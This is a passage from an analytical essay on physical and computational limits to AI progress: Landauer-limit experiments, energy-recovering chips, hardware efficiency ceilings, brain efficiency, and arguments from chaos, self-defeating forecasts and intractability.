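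A more recent experiment uses a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance when cold. A magnetic field can pass through a superconducting film inside a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied single vortices in a niobium film at 4.2 K. At some spots in the film, a vortex can rest in either of two neighbouring positions, which could stand for 0 and 1. The experimenters pushed a vortex back and forth with an alternating current, tracked it with a magnetic sensor that can detect movements of about 0.3 nanometres, and calculated the work from how far the motion lagged behind the push. The least work for a cycle in which the vortex reliably switched both ways was four times the Landauer limit for that temperature.

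This was not an erasure, because a steady back-and-forth push does not reset anything. The paper's claim that erasing a vortex bit would take less than ten times the energy limit comes from numerical analysis. The bit also needs a refrigerator, and Amir (2026) points out in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that this considerably shrinks its claimed million-fold advantage over present chips. A perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 K would bring the total energy to four times the limit at 300 K, and real refrigerators use more.

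| Experiment | Operation | Energy per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Bead in laser trap (Bérut and colleagues) | Erasure, extrapolated to infinite time | 0.72 kT |
| Particle in feedback trap (Jun and colleagues) | Erasure, extrapolated to infinite time | 0.71 ± 0.03 kT |
| Same trap | No erasure, extrapolated to infinite time | 0.05 ± 0.03 kT |
| Nanomagnets (Hong and colleagues) | Erasure, first set | 1.45 ± 0.35 kT |
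| Nanomagnets | Erasure, second set | 1.0 ± 0.22 kT |
| Vortex at 4.2 K (Fridman and colleagues) | Switching back and forth | about 2.8 kT |

Physicists have tested quantum memories as well. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites an experiment that confirmed the principle for a single atom.

### The cost of speed

All the results close to 0.69 kT come from very slow erasure. For an erasure that takes a time τ, the average heat is approximately

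Q = kT ln 2 + B/τ

where B is a constant that depends on the device. The second term is friction. Pushing a particle a distance L in time τ means moving it at a speed of L/τ, and the drag of the water is proportional to speed. The work against drag is therefore γL²/τ, where γ is the friction coefficient, so halving the time doubles the extra heat.

For a small particle, γ equals kT/D, where D measures how fast the particle diffuses, so the extra work is kT times L²/D, divided by τ. In the feedback trap, L is 5 micrometres and L²/D is about 15 seconds, so a 15-second cycle should take roughly 1 kT of extra work. Jun and colleagues measured 1.39 kT, which brings the total to three times the Landauer limit. Getting within 10% of the limit would take about five minutes per bit. In the control without erasure, the extra work was almost the same, 1.48 kT, as expected if it comes from moving the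 particle.

The bead in the laser trap also dissipated less heat when it was pushed more slowly. Bérut and colleagues found that the heat above the limit was B divided by the duration of the push, with B equal to 8.15 kT-seconds, so a five-second push dissipates about 2.3 kT in total and a 25-second push about 1.0 kT. The test with magnets was also slow, and a full sweep of the fields took 20 minutes.

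A computer need not take minutes to erase a bit with little heat. The constant B shrinks with the square of the distance, so a particle that moved 5 nanometres instead of 5 micrometres, with the same diffusion, could complete the erasure in a millionth of the time for the same heat. Better procedures also help. Jun and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the best way to erase a bit in a fixed time involves sudden changes in the shape of the wells. Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Quantum Mpemba Speedups in the Thermodynamics of Landauer Erasure*, calculates that some quantum memories could be erased faster and with less heat from a hotter starting state than from a colder one, still without going below the limit.

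A forecaster who uses kT ln 2 as the energy needed to erase a bit in a fast chip is therefore assuming that B/τ is negligible. The calculation still gives a valid upper bound on efficiency, but that bound may be far above what the chip can achieve, and nobody can tell how far without knowing B for the device.

### Results below kT ln 2

The limit applies only to averages, so single cycles in these experiments often use less energy than kT ln 2, and in some cycles the particle even takes heat from the water.

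Unreliable erasure can also look like a violation of the limit. In one series with a 40-second push, Bérut and colleagues measured only 0.59 kT in the successful cycles. But the push was so weak that one cycle in five failed, which lowers the limit to 0.19 kT. The average over all cycles was 0.26 kT, above this lower limit.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which erasing a bit took less than kT ln 2 of work because the memory's two wells had different shapes. The derivation of kT ln 2 assumes that the states representing 0 and 1 fill equal volumes, so it does not apply to this memory.

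*Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) reports an experiment on a memory run by a feedback loop, in which slow erasure normally takes 0.69 kT, the usual limit. Delaying the loop's switching made the feedback cool the memory, and the average heat fell to 0.54 kT, 22% below the limit. The opposite setting made the feedback warm the memory, and the average work rose to 0.89 kT. An ordinary memory 22% colder than its surroundings would have a limit of 0.54 kT, so the feedback is in effect a refrigerator. Refrigeration takes energy, which these figures leave out because they cover only the memory.

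No device in these tests has gone below the limit under the conditions that the derivation assumes. This is good evidence for the theory, but it cannot show that no device ever could, since experimenters have tested only a few kinds of memory. Bérut and colleagues say that the limit applies to any device or material, but they infer this from the universality of thermodynamics, not from their bead experiment. These measurements would do little to persuade someone who doubted that the second law held for some exotic machine, though there is no good reason for that doubt.

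### From one bit to a processor

The measurements also leave out most of the energy the experimenters used. Jun and colleagues exclude the camera, the computer and the lighting, and Hong and colleagues exclude losses in the equipment that produces the magnetic fields. In the 2012 experiment, the laser beam carried at least 15 milliwatts, or about 0.4 joules over a 25-second push, which is more than 10²⁰ times the heat from erasing the bit.

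These exclusions are reasonable in a test of Landauer's principle, which concerns the memory and its surroundings, but not in an estimate for a processor, which must count all the energy used. They also mean that the experiments cannot settle Norton's claim that whatever drives a computation must create entropy.

Ordinary chips, which are made with a technology called CMOS, use far more energy than the limit. In 2012, Bérut and colleagues put them at about 1,000 times the limit and cited predictions that they would reach it within a couple of decades. That now looks very unlikely. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) cites an industry projection that the energy of a typical logic signal will stop falling by about 2030, at around 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules), which is 70,000 times the Landauer limit at 300 K.

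### Circuits that recover energy

A chip represents a bit by the electric charge on a tiny piece of circuit. If the circuit has capacitance C and voltage V, the charge stores ½CV² of energy. An ordinary chip turns this energy into heat whenever it discharges the circuit. An energy-recovering or "adiabatic" chip moves the charge gradually and returns most of the energy to a special power supply, which reuses it in the next cycle.

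Single-bit operations that don't erase information can lose far less energy than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* describes an experiment that did this by moving charge slowly through a resistor. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* reports a loss of 0.01 kT, about a seventieth of the limit, for a reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT. This result supports the view that the limit applies only to erasure.

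Whole circuits are much harder. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. The logic in these chips draws about as much power as ordinary logic, and the saving depends on how much of that power the special supply can recycle, so even a chip with excellent logic would save nothing if its supply were wasteful.

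*RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing these circuits, explains why they also need reversible logic. The charge can return to the supply only if the circuit undoes its computation. If the circuit erases a bit instead, it loses energy on the scale of the whole ½CV², not kT ln 2. Undoing computations takes extra wires and steps, so the software compares that overhead with the energy saved, using a model of the circuit's energy use rather than measurements on a chip. As with the bead, running an adiabatic circuit half as fast roughly halves the energy it loses.

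The best-known recent chip is Ice River, from the London startup Vaire. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* notes that its energy-recycling supply is on the chip. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports an "energy-recovery factor" of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder circuit, with data moving at 500 megahertz. If the factor is the energy used without recovery divided by the energy used with it, the savings are 44% and 29%. The second would match the roughly 30% cut reported in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*.

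These are Vaire's own figures, and no outside laboratory appears to have published a test of them. Vaire said in May 2025 that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that nobody had independently verified the results. The circuits are also very simple. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic basic and unoptimised and put more effort into the power supply.

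Even if the figures are right, a 44% saving on a signal of 0.2 femtojoules would leave it at about 39,000 times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2.

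## Hardware ceilings calculated from idealised models

The gap between present chips and the Landauer limit interests forecasters because it suggests how much more computation people could get from the same electricity. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) tries to estimate this gap. The paper examines how far AI could advance before reaching physical limits if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Forethought calls it a rough research note and warns that it has limited confidence in the methods.

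### Erasures per FLOP

The calculation for chips has three steps:

1. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature.
2. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers, or 16 bits, and puts out one number of 8 bits, so 8 bits disappear. Intermediate results add a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10.
3. Dividing gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³ FLOP/J, so efficiency could rise by a factor of three million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

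The ceiling depends on the assumption that each FLOP requires 10 erasures. If the true figure is 1,000, the ceiling falls to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J, which leaves room for a 30,000-fold improvement. According to *AI energy use*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, chips would reach the lower ceiling in about 31 years and the higher one in about 44.

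A thousand bit erasures per 8-bit FLOP is a reasonable guess for today's circuits, in which nearly every gate erases information. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that an efficient chip would use 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per 4-bit FLOP. They assume this number grows with the square of the precision, which gives 120 to 12,000 switches at 8 bits. If each switch erases one bit, 1,000 is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. To get down to 10 erasures, a chip would have to undo most of its intermediate results instead of erasing them. Forethought presents its ceiling as the limit for non-reversible computing, but a multiplier that reached it would be mostly reversible inside.

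The number of erasures per FLOP could also be lower than 10. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying an input by a stored weight (a number learned in training) and adding the product to a running total. If the machine keeps the input and the weight, it can recover the old total by subtracting the product, so in whole-number arithmetic this step need not erase anything. In *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, Tkachenko (2025) studies networks that compute by letting a physical system settle into equilibrium, and finds that their minimum energy depends on their memory, not their arithmetic. Such machines may have no fixed number of erasures per FLOP.

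Choosing between 10 and 1,000 means choosing how much detail to model. We count 8 lost bits if we describe a multiplier only by its inputs and output, but hundreds if we describe every gate. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that comparisons of energy efficiency are meaningful only when people state which description they are using, where the system ends and when it resets. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the Landauer limit in bit operations per joule and does not convert it to FLOP/J, on the grounds that the comparison is only qualitative. It also puts the sustained efficiency of 2026 hardware at 10¹² FLOP/J, a tenth of Forethought's starting figure, which would add an order of magnitude to the room for improvement.

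The choice of unit matters even more when the unit is larger than a FLOP. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that one token takes 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours, or 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic limit. These figures are consistent if the limit covers only the roughly 17 bits needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. The ratio would then compare the chip with an imaginary machine that picks the right token with almost no computation.

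| Unit | Present energy use as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| One gate switching (*Photons = Tokens*) | 10³ to 10⁶ |
| One FLOP, at 1,000 erasures | about 10⁴·⁵ |
| One FLOP, at 10 erasures (Forethought) | about 10⁶·⁵ |
| One token (*Photons = Tokens*) | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |

### Software and chip production

Forethought also estimates ceilings for better software and for making more chips. It measures all three in "effective compute", where halving the computation a program needs for the same result counts the same as doubling the hardware.

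For software, Forethought starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning. It assumes that training GPT-6, an OpenAI model that did not yet exist, would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If a FLOP is equally useful in both, training could become at least five orders of magnitude more efficient. The brain is probably not the best possible learner, because people spend little of their lives on focused study, the material they learn from could be much better, and evolution, which produced the brain, is a blind search. Davidson and Houlden, whose estimate Forethought uses, think these factors could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

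This estimate does not rest on any law of nature. The first five orders of magnitude depend on a guess about how much a FLOP in a brain is worth, and the rest depend on judgements about how badly people learn. The argument neither rules out a gain of 20 orders of magnitude nor guarantees one of 9, and Forethought says "possibly more".

The estimate for chip production is based partly on physics. AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing everything the Sun emits would add about 9 more, for a total of 14.

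The Sun's output is a real limit for anything that runs on sunlight, but the smaller figure is also extreme. The world uses energy at a rate of roughly 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is about a third of all the sunlight that strikes the planet. No physical law stops AI from using more than 30% of the electricity. The calculation also covers only energy, and leaves out whether anyone could find the materials or build the factories.

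Forethought adds the three ceilings to get about 23 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, or 32 using all the Sun's energy. Adding orders of magnitude multiplies the underlying factors, so errors in them multiply too. Assuming 1,000 erasures per FLOP instead of 10 would lower the total by two orders of magnitude, and the range for software alone spans six.

### A ceiling for ordinary chips

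For chips of the present kind, Forethought expects only about 2 orders of magnitude of improvement, a figure it takes from Ho and colleagues. Their model adds up the two largest uses of energy in a FLOP:

E = QN + CLNV²

The first term is the heat from switching transistors, where Q is the heat per switch and N is the number of switches. The second is the energy lost in charging wires, where C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the length of wire per switch and V is the voltage. The model assumes one wire for each switch.

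| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Earlier estimates, 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier, with and without overheads |
| Wire capacitance | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m | From a tenth of today's value up to today's |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the spacing between transistors |
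| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Lowest practical value, and an industry projection |

The range for the number of switches, for example, starts at 30 because a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors and perhaps a tenth of them switch at any one time. The maximum allows for control circuits and other overheads. Ho and colleagues checked these overheads against Nvidia's H100 and found roughly ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier would need.

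They then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers. Dividing by 16 to convert to 16-bit numbers gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, so the remaining improvement could easily be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach the limit in 11 to 21 years.

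Ho and colleagues call their figure an upper bound, but they also give a 50% chance that improvement stops at or before it, so it is a middle estimate of where the ceiling lies. The paper's printed efficiency range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, matches multiplying by V, but the formula has V², which gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. Correcting this moves the middle of that range by a factor of about four and should move the combined estimate by less, so it matters little next to the stated uncertainty.

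The ceiling covers digital chips that store data as electric charge, erase bits freely and keep memory separate from logic. It excludes analog computing, computing with light or magnetic spin, adiabatic circuits, computing inside memory, and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes.

A 200-fold ceiling on CMOS does not rule out much larger gains from other kinds of hardware. A thermodynamic computer, for example, uses the random thermal motion of its parts to calculate. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates that such a machine, running a small network that recognises handwritten digits, would use about 10⁵ kT per digit, compared with 5 × 10¹² kT for a digital chip, an improvement of more than ten million-fold. The estimate is for a theoretical design and may well prove optimistic.

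Epoch AI still uses the 2023 ceiling in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, to cap how much computation a dollar can buy. It warns that other bottlenecks could impose a limit sooner. Hardware has moved slightly closer to the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Meta's MTIA chip at 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP/J for 16-bit numbers, which leaves room for about a 140-fold improvement.

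### Is the brain near the limit?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it is already close to the limit of efficiency, engineers who match it will gain little more from better hardware. If it is a million times below the limit, AI could pass human ability and still rapidly get cheaper and faster. People who debate AI risk call this a "fast takeoff".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, claimed that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires. He pointed to the thousands of ions that a nerve fibre has to pump across its membrane for each signal. Jacob Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, had argued that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. His argument runs as follows:

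1. The Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) per bit. A switch with that little energy flips at random, so a reliable one needs 0.1 to 1 eV, and ordinary hardware turns all of it into heat.
2. Sending a bit along a wire costs about the same again for every nanometre. For all the wiring in a brain, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.
3. A synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, in effect multiplies two numbers by letting charged particles through. Doing this with 8-bit accuracy takes about 100,000 particles, which adds another 0.1 to 1 watt across the brain.
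4. The brain runs on about 10 watts by his figures, so it cannot be very wasteful.

The 2023 post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects each of the first three steps. A reliable bit needs a lot of stored energy, but a machine can recover most of it and must lose only kT ln 2 when it erases the bit. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Physics doesn't require a multiplier to be analog. By the post's count, the minimum energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 eV, compared with roughly 6,000 eV in Cannell's model.

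Cannell replied in the comments that he had only ever meant conventional irreversible computers, which include every GPU and every brain, and accepted that he should say so more consistently. This is a large concession, because "the brain is near the limit for machines built like brains and GPUs" is much weaker than "the brain is near the thermodynamic limit", and only the stronger claim is backed by the second law of thermodynamics. Cannell thinks the weaker claim is enough, because the scenario he was arguing against has an AI improving itself quickly on ordinary chips. He has some support for setting reversible computing aside. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Wolpert said that statistical physicists regard it as a non-starter.

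Cannell also replied that an eraser can only achieve kT ln 2 if it takes infinitely long and fails half the time. He is right about the time, but the eraser doesn't have to fail. The formula for unreliable erasure gives a minimum energy of zero for an eraser that fails half the time, and kT ln 2 for one that always works. The feedback trap of Jun and colleagues held its particle behind a barrier of 13 kT, or about 0.34 eV, and still came close to kT ln 2 (about 0.69 kT) per erasure when run slowly.

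Norton's argument about fluctuations would slightly support Cannell. If a step must create 25k of entropy (where k is Boltzmann's constant) to complete reliably, it dissipates about 0.65 eV at room temperature, which is within Cannell's range. However, Norton's minimum applies to each step, so it doesn't justify assigning a minimum energy to every bit and every nanometre of wire.

Cannell's minimum energy for sending data along a wire also looks too high for some conventional hardware. At 0.1 volts, with elaborate error correction, it is about 10⁻²⁰ joules per bit per nanometre. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that 10-gigabit Ethernet uses 2 to 5 watts at each end to send data over 100 metres of copper. That is 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, which is below Cannell's minimum.

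Cannell also argues that a brain shrunk tenfold at the same power would reach about 1,180 K. He calculates this from the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which covers only radiated heat, but blood cools brains, and moving air or liquid cools chips. Another reader calculated that water flowing at 100 metres per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts.

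Estimating how close the brain is to the Landauer limit also requires a bridging assumption about how many bits the brain erases. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), a preprint, concludes that the brain uses 1.26 times the limit. It assumes 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and 128 erasures per operation, which gives a minimum of 2.37 watts, compared with the roughly 3 watts the brain spends on computing and communication. With 10¹⁵ operations per second, the figure Cannell uses, and 10 erasures per operation, the minimum is 0.00003 watts and the brain uses 100,000 times the limit. The preprint gives no good reason to think that a synapse performs the equivalent of double-precision arithmetic, so its result is little evidence of how close the brain is to the limit.

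The physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020). He noted that cells sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Wolpert, by contrast, presumed that evolution had highly optimised the brain because it consumes so much energy. Both could be right if evolution did about as well as it could with ions and membranes, but these are a poor way to compute.

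### From energy to takeoff

Some people have used the Landauer limit to argue against a fast takeoff. They argue that more intelligence needs more computation, which needs more energy, which takes years to supply. The essayist Gwern Branwen objected that the limit proves this only when combined with a great many other assumptions, all more doubtful than the limit. He also asked what an AI with another 20 orders of magnitude of computation would be unable to do that one with 10 orders of magnitude more or fewer could, and why it would matter if a transformation took a week instead of a day.

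Branwen's complaint is fair. The argument depends on at least four premises: nobody builds reversible or quantum computers in time, AI cannot learn to use computation much more efficiently, present hardware is already close to the limit, and the AI cannot draw more power. The last is plainly false over a wide range. Cannell himself estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network on about a megawatt, if someone knew how to train it. Each copy would use a kilowatt, a hundred times as much as a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $900 a year, a negligible expense for nearly any employer.

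### Approximation, idealisation and bounds

All these ceilings come from models that leave things out. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes two ways of doing so. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealisation is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties roughly match those of the real one. He gives the example of an object falling through thin air, whose speed after time t is

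v = (g/k)(1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures friction. Early in the fall, v = gt is nearly right. As a rough description of this object, it is an approximation. It is also an exact description of an object falling in a vacuum, and anyone who reasons about that second object is using an idealisation.

Sometimes the imaginary system does not behave as the approximation suggests. Suppose we stretch a sphere of radius 1 into a longer and longer ellipsoid. The ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, so that figure is accurate for very long ellipsoids. But the infinitely long shape is a cylinder, and its ratio is 2.

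No computer could run exactly at the Landauer limit, which is kT ln 2 of heat per erased bit. Slower erasures release heat closer to this limit, but an infinitely slow erasure would never finish. The limit is therefore a good approximation for very slow machines, but not an idealisation, because there is no system that it describes exactly. Norton uses thermodynamically reversible processes to illustrate how people mistake approximations for idealisations.

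For a ceiling, the direction of an error matters more than its size. Air only slows a falling object, so v = gt is an upper bound on its speed throughout the fall, even near the end, when it is a poor approximation. The bound would fail if something other than gravity also pushed the object downward. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a standard view among philosophers that idealisations in an explanation are harmless if they distort only irrelevant details. An upper bound can hold even when the model distorts highly relevant details, as long as every distortion overstates the machine's performance.

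Forethought's chip ceiling mostly passes this test. It leaves out wires, errors and the extra energy needed to run faster, and including any of them would lower the result. A strict bound would use 8 erasures instead of 10, which gives a ceiling of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J for any room-temperature machine that erases 8 bits per FLOP. Using 1,000 erasures gives a better estimate of what ordinary circuits might achieve but a worse bound, because a better-designed multiplier could exceed it.

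The model of Ho and colleagues makes its ceiling too high by counting only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, although by their figures sending one bit across a present chip takes four times as much energy as a whole 16-bit FLOP. Other assumptions could make the ceiling too low, namely that voltage can't go below 0.1 V (the theoretical minimum is 0.036 V) and that wire capacitance can fall at most tenfold. Their result is therefore an informed estimate for CMOS and not a bound on other technologies. Cannell's argument applies even more narrowly, because another design could avoid analog synapses, charged wires and the loss of all stored energy.

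Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, assumes that a trend will continue as well as that a design will stay the same. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, had grown only 30-fold in 20 years. If that trend continued and developers did not let the time spent fetching data more than double, the computation usable in a training run could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. The article described this as a world that gets GPT-5 in 2040. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in 2025, although the name alone does not show how much computation went into it. The article also lists ways around the bandwidth limit, such as stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often. It says that silicon transistors would reach their minimum size by about 2030, but that transistors made of other materials could be smaller.

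Bounds that hold for every design tend to be too loose to be very informative. A 20-watt brain at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, whatever it is made of. Open Philanthropy, in notes from an interview with the physicist Jared Kaplan, compares using such a bound to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. Kaplan still found the bound useful for answering people who say we have no idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it would require simulating its biophysics in great detail.

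## Arguments that a capability is impossible

Capabilities are harder to define than hardware limits, which apply to quantities with agreed units, such as FLOP per joule. To show that a machine could never predict the stock market or master a language, one must first specify exactly what the machine would have to do, in which cases, how reliably, and with how much time and information.

Small changes to a task's description can turn it from impossible to easy. If an encryption scheme is sound, working out the key from the encrypted messages alone is practically impossible, but reading the messages may not be. A theorem about computing keys does not limit other ways of getting at the messages. Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists some that the US National Security Agency has used, such as stealing keys, tapping the cables between data centres and intercepting computers in the post to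 plant bugs.

Most arguments that a capability is impossible start from a theorem about a precisely defined task and add a premise about the physical world. They then need a step connecting that task to what real AI systems do, and this step is usually the weakest.

### Chaos and pinball

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An error that starts at δ₀ grows to about δ₀ exp(λt) after time t, where λ measures how chaotic the system is. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast stays useful for a time of

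T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The forecast horizon T therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the first measurement. Each tenfold increase in precision adds the same 2.3/λ to the horizon.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example. Three round bumpers with a radius R of 2 cm stand in a triangle, separated by gaps L of 5 cm, and a ball bounces among them without friction. Take two possible paths for the ball that start out parallel, a tiny distance d apart:

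1. The bumper is curved, so the two paths hit it at points where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least d/R.
2. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference. The paths now diverge at an angle of at least 2d/R.
3. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next bumper, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart. This is five times the distance at the start.

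After N bounces, the error in the ball's position is at least 5ᴺ times its initial size. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody could predict whether the ball will hit or miss the next one.

| Error at the start | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
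| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 21.9 |

Measuring a pinball's starting position to the width of an atom instead of a tenth of a millimetre, a millionfold improvement, extends the prediction by fewer than nine bounces. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces.

The figure of 12 bounces assumes that nobody can place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. Heninger bases this on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which the more exact an object's position is, the less exact its velocity must be. But the principle is much less restrictive for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, it allows a starting error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would extend the forecast to about 22 bounces. Heat is a better reason for a limit near 12, because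 it makes the atoms in the bumpers jiggle by far more than 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The argument is still robust because the number of predictable bounces grows with the logarithm of the precision, so a ten-million-fold mistake about the achievable precision changes the answer by only ten bounces.

The inference from chaos to limits on AI is much less secure. Chaos rules out a long, detailed forecast of one path, but many tasks don't need one. AI Impacts, the research group that published the pinball analysis, notes that the statistics of chaotic motion often remain predictable. For example, someone who can't predict where the ball will be after 20 bounces may still be able to predict how long balls usually stay among the bumpers.

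Pinball players can also avoid the chaos. Heninger notes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, so they rarely have to make difficult predictions. Branwen quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann, "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A machine that could nudge the ball after every bounce would only need to predict one bounce ahead. If it measured the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error might grow to about half a millimetre before the next nudge corrected it.

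The pinball result therefore limits an AI system only if its goal depends on a long forecast of a chaotic system that it cannot influence along the way. Picking a winning lottery ball from a film of the machine starting up might be such a goal, but running a factory is not.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Another limit on prediction would remain even if there were no chaos and the predictor could measure everything perfectly. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle. He thought it could predict everything that would happen in a deterministic universe.

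Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if a Laplacean intelligence had to reveal its prediction to a device built to do the opposite of what it predicts. The device is a box with a red light and a green light, running a program that a beginner could write. It flashes red if given the prediction "green" and green if given "red", so any prediction announced to it is wrong. A faster computer or better data would not help, because the announcement is one of the causes of what the box does.

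This looks like a paradox, because in a deterministic universe the past fixes the future, so a predictor that knew the whole past should get the right answer. Ismael replies that a predictor inside the universe can never know enough. In Newton's physics, a list of past events fixes a later event only if nothing outside the list could interfere, and no amount of observation can show that the list is complete. In special relativity, some of what determines the flash a second from now is too far away for any signal from it to have reached the predictor yet.

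The result shows only that no predictor can announce a correct forecast to every possible subject, including a device designed to make the forecast wrong. It does not rule out a correct forecast that is kept secret, or one by a bystander who hears the announcement and predicts that the device will do the opposite. Ismael adds that forecasts have a negligible effect on the tides in New Zealand but can be very disruptive when they are about people, who read election forecasts before deciding whether to vote and trade shares based on each other's predictions.

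Even a public forecast about people can be right if the forecaster allows for its effect on them. Suppose that announcing a turnout of x per cent leads to an actual turnout of 70 − x/4 per cent, because people stay at home when they expect others to vote. A forecaster who announces 56 per cent will be correct, since 70 − 56/4 = 56. No announced forecast can be correct for the box with two lights, because it always switches.

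No system can correctly predict a box that is shown the prediction and then does the opposite, and such a box is easy to build. But to conclude that AI systems will be poor at predicting people, one must also assume that they have to reveal their forecasts to people who want to defy them and are able to. The limit applies somewhat in markets, because a machine that trades on a forecast reveals a little of it by moving the price. It barely applies to a system that predicts, without telling its users, which of them will click on an advertisement.

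### Learning to behave like a person

Other arguments concern the amount of computation a task needs. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Intractable problems can need about 2ⁿ steps. When n is about 400, this exceeds Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ operations for the whole universe.

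*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that producing human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. The argument concerns a hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

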